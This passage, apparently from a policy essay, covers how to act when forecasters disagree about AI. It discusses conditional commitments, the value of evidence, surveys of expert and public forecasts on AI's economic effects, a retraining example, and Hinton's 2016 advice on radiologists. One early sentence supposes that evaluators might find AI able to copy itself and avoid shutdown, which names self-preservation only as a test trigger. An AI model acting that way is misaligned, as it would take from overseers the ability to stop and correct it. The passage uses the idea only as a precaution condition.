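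It can also be worth accepting some disadvantages to keep a choice reversible. For example, a government can repeal a reporting rule in a year, but rebuilding a profession it has stopped training would take much longer. Waiting is not always reversible, however, because if the concerned group is right, a government that waits for proof may be too late to do anything about the danger.

People who disagree about how likely an event is may still agree on what to do if it happens. Suppose a government promises to take a precaution costing $5 billion if evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gives that finding a 1% chance, so she expects the promise to cost $50 million on average. The median concerned participant gives it a 25% chance and expects the promise to cost $1.25 billion, but thinks the precaution would be worth much more. Both can therefore accept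 the promise. It works only if the government names the evaluator and the test beforehand, or people will argue about whether the condition has been met. The promise is also useless if the danger arrives before the evidence.

### Paying for better evidence

The value of evidence depends on whether it could change the decision. Suppose a precaution that costs 5 units would prevent a loss of 100. A listener who gives each group an even chance of being right should pay the 5, because her expected loss without the precaution is 10.06. If a study could first tell her which group was right, she would pay 5 half the time, and the other half she would skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of 0.12. Her average cost would fall to 2.56, so she should pay up to 2.44 for the study. No study can settle the whole dispute, but some can settle parts of it.

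A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute identified evidence that would bring two groups of forecasters closer together. Eight experts, most with experience of AI research and all with some experience of forecasting AI, gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast for a two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. High scores on a set of day-long tasks would have been much less informative, because many participants already expected AI to achieve them by 2027. A funder who wanted to reduce this disagreement should therefore pay for tests of month-long projects.

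Those tests would not settle how faster progress would affect society. Survey participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. These figures are rough because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that the two groups will still disagree widely about AI's effects even when its abilities are measured more precisely.

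### What divides forecasts of the economy

Economists also disagree more about AI's effects than about its abilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy overall and under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030, similar to those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

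| Group | Annual growth in 2045–2049: overall | Annual growth in 2045–2049: if rapid | Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050: overall | Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050: if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

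These medians look fairly close, but individuals within each group disagreed much more. Participants estimated both the chance of each scenario and its effects, so the researchers could separate disagreement about the two. Suppose two economists expect 2.5% growth without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If they instead agree on a 14% chance, but one expects rapid progress to bring 2% growth and the other 7%, their forecasts differ by 0.7 points. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was of this second kind, about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

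The scenarios, however, describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for around 2050. One economist may have assumed that AI would keep improving after 2030, and another that it would level off. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI's later abilities. The response rate is an even bigger concern than in AI Impacts' surveys, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed this one. The researchers did adjust the economists' results for experience and continent.

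The groups differed more clearly over policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. Gloomier forecasts don't seem to explain the difference, because the public expected slightly more people to be in the labour force in 2050 than the economists did. People may value security more than economists do, or expect the policies to work better. Either would fit Menon and Zhang's finding that hearing a forecast hardly changed Americans' views on policy.

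### Planning a retraining scheme

Suppose an official has money to train 1,000 people, either for business administration or for care work. The economists' forecasts give her some reason to prefer care. The economists expected that, if AI progress is rapid, care and service jobs would grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while office and other white-collar jobs would stay at about a fifth. But care is not a safe choice under every forecast, because the public expected the share of care and service jobs to fall to 42% in the same scenario.

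She could also train 500 people for care now and wait two years to choose the course for the other 500. The table shows how many trainees might have jobs five years after training. The figures for the first two plans are invented. Those for the third assume that she makes the right choice after two years and that 30 people miss out on a job because of the delay.

| Plan | Slow or moderate progress | Rapid progress | Average if rapid progress has a 14% chance |
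|---|---|---|---|
| All administration | 700 | 200 | 630 |
| All care | 600 | 650 | 607 |
| Half care now, half decided later | 620 | 620 | 620 |

If the chance of rapid progress is 14%, as the economists estimate, training everyone for administration gives the best average, but only by 10 jobs, and it does very badly if progress is rapid. The delayed plan has the best average if that chance is between 16% and 40%. An official who doesn't know whether to believe 10% or 30% could reasonably accept a slightly lower average to avoid the worst result.

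The delayed plan depends on useful evidence arriving in time. If her choice in two years were no better than a coin toss, the plan would average about 583 jobs, fewer than either of the others. She should therefore decide now what evidence would make her choose care for the remaining places. Economists disagree most about what capable AI would do to jobs, so she needs evidence about whether her trainees would find work. A large fall in local vacancies for administrators, while other vacancies held steady, would be a better trigger than a benchmark score.

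### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do, but his advice also depended on a forecast that hospitals would then want far fewer radiologists. The first could come true without the second. If there had been an 80% chance that AI would read scans better than people within ten years, and a 30% chance that, if it did, the need for radiologists would fall greatly, the chance of both would have been only 24%.

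Many medical students had the same worry, though surveys can't show how much of it was due to Hinton. In a Canadian survey of 322 students by Gong and colleagues (2019), 67.7% agreed that AI would reduce demand for radiologists, and 29.3% thought it would replace them in the foreseeable future. Among students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, about a sixth said anxiety about AI would keep them from considering it. Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 students in the UK, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. These are stated intentions, and some of the students may have become radiologists anyway.

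Demand for radiologists grew. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, some 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. In Karger and colleagues' survey, which ended in February 2026, health professionals were among the occupations that economists most expected to grow by 2030.

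This happened although AI became widely available in radiology, where the US regulator had cleared more than 700 models, according to Mousa. But many of these detect only particular conditions, and radiologists also carry out procedures, choose scans and discuss results with other doctors. In one study Mousa cites, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can also lead hospitals to order more scans. If AI let radiologists work 50% faster while the amount of work rose by 60%, hospitals would need about 7% more radiologists (1.6 / 1.5 ≈ 1.07).

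Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, which would make radiologists more efficient and accurate. That is a much weaker claim about jobs than his original advice implied, and it could still prove too cautious if AI takes over more of the work.

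Even someone who found Hinton's forecast persuasive in 2016 had good reason to reject his advice to stop training radiologists. If hospitals had kept training them and he had been right, there would have been too many, but some could have moved to other specialties. If hospitals had stopped and he had been wrong, the resulting shortage would have lasted for years, because training a radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school.
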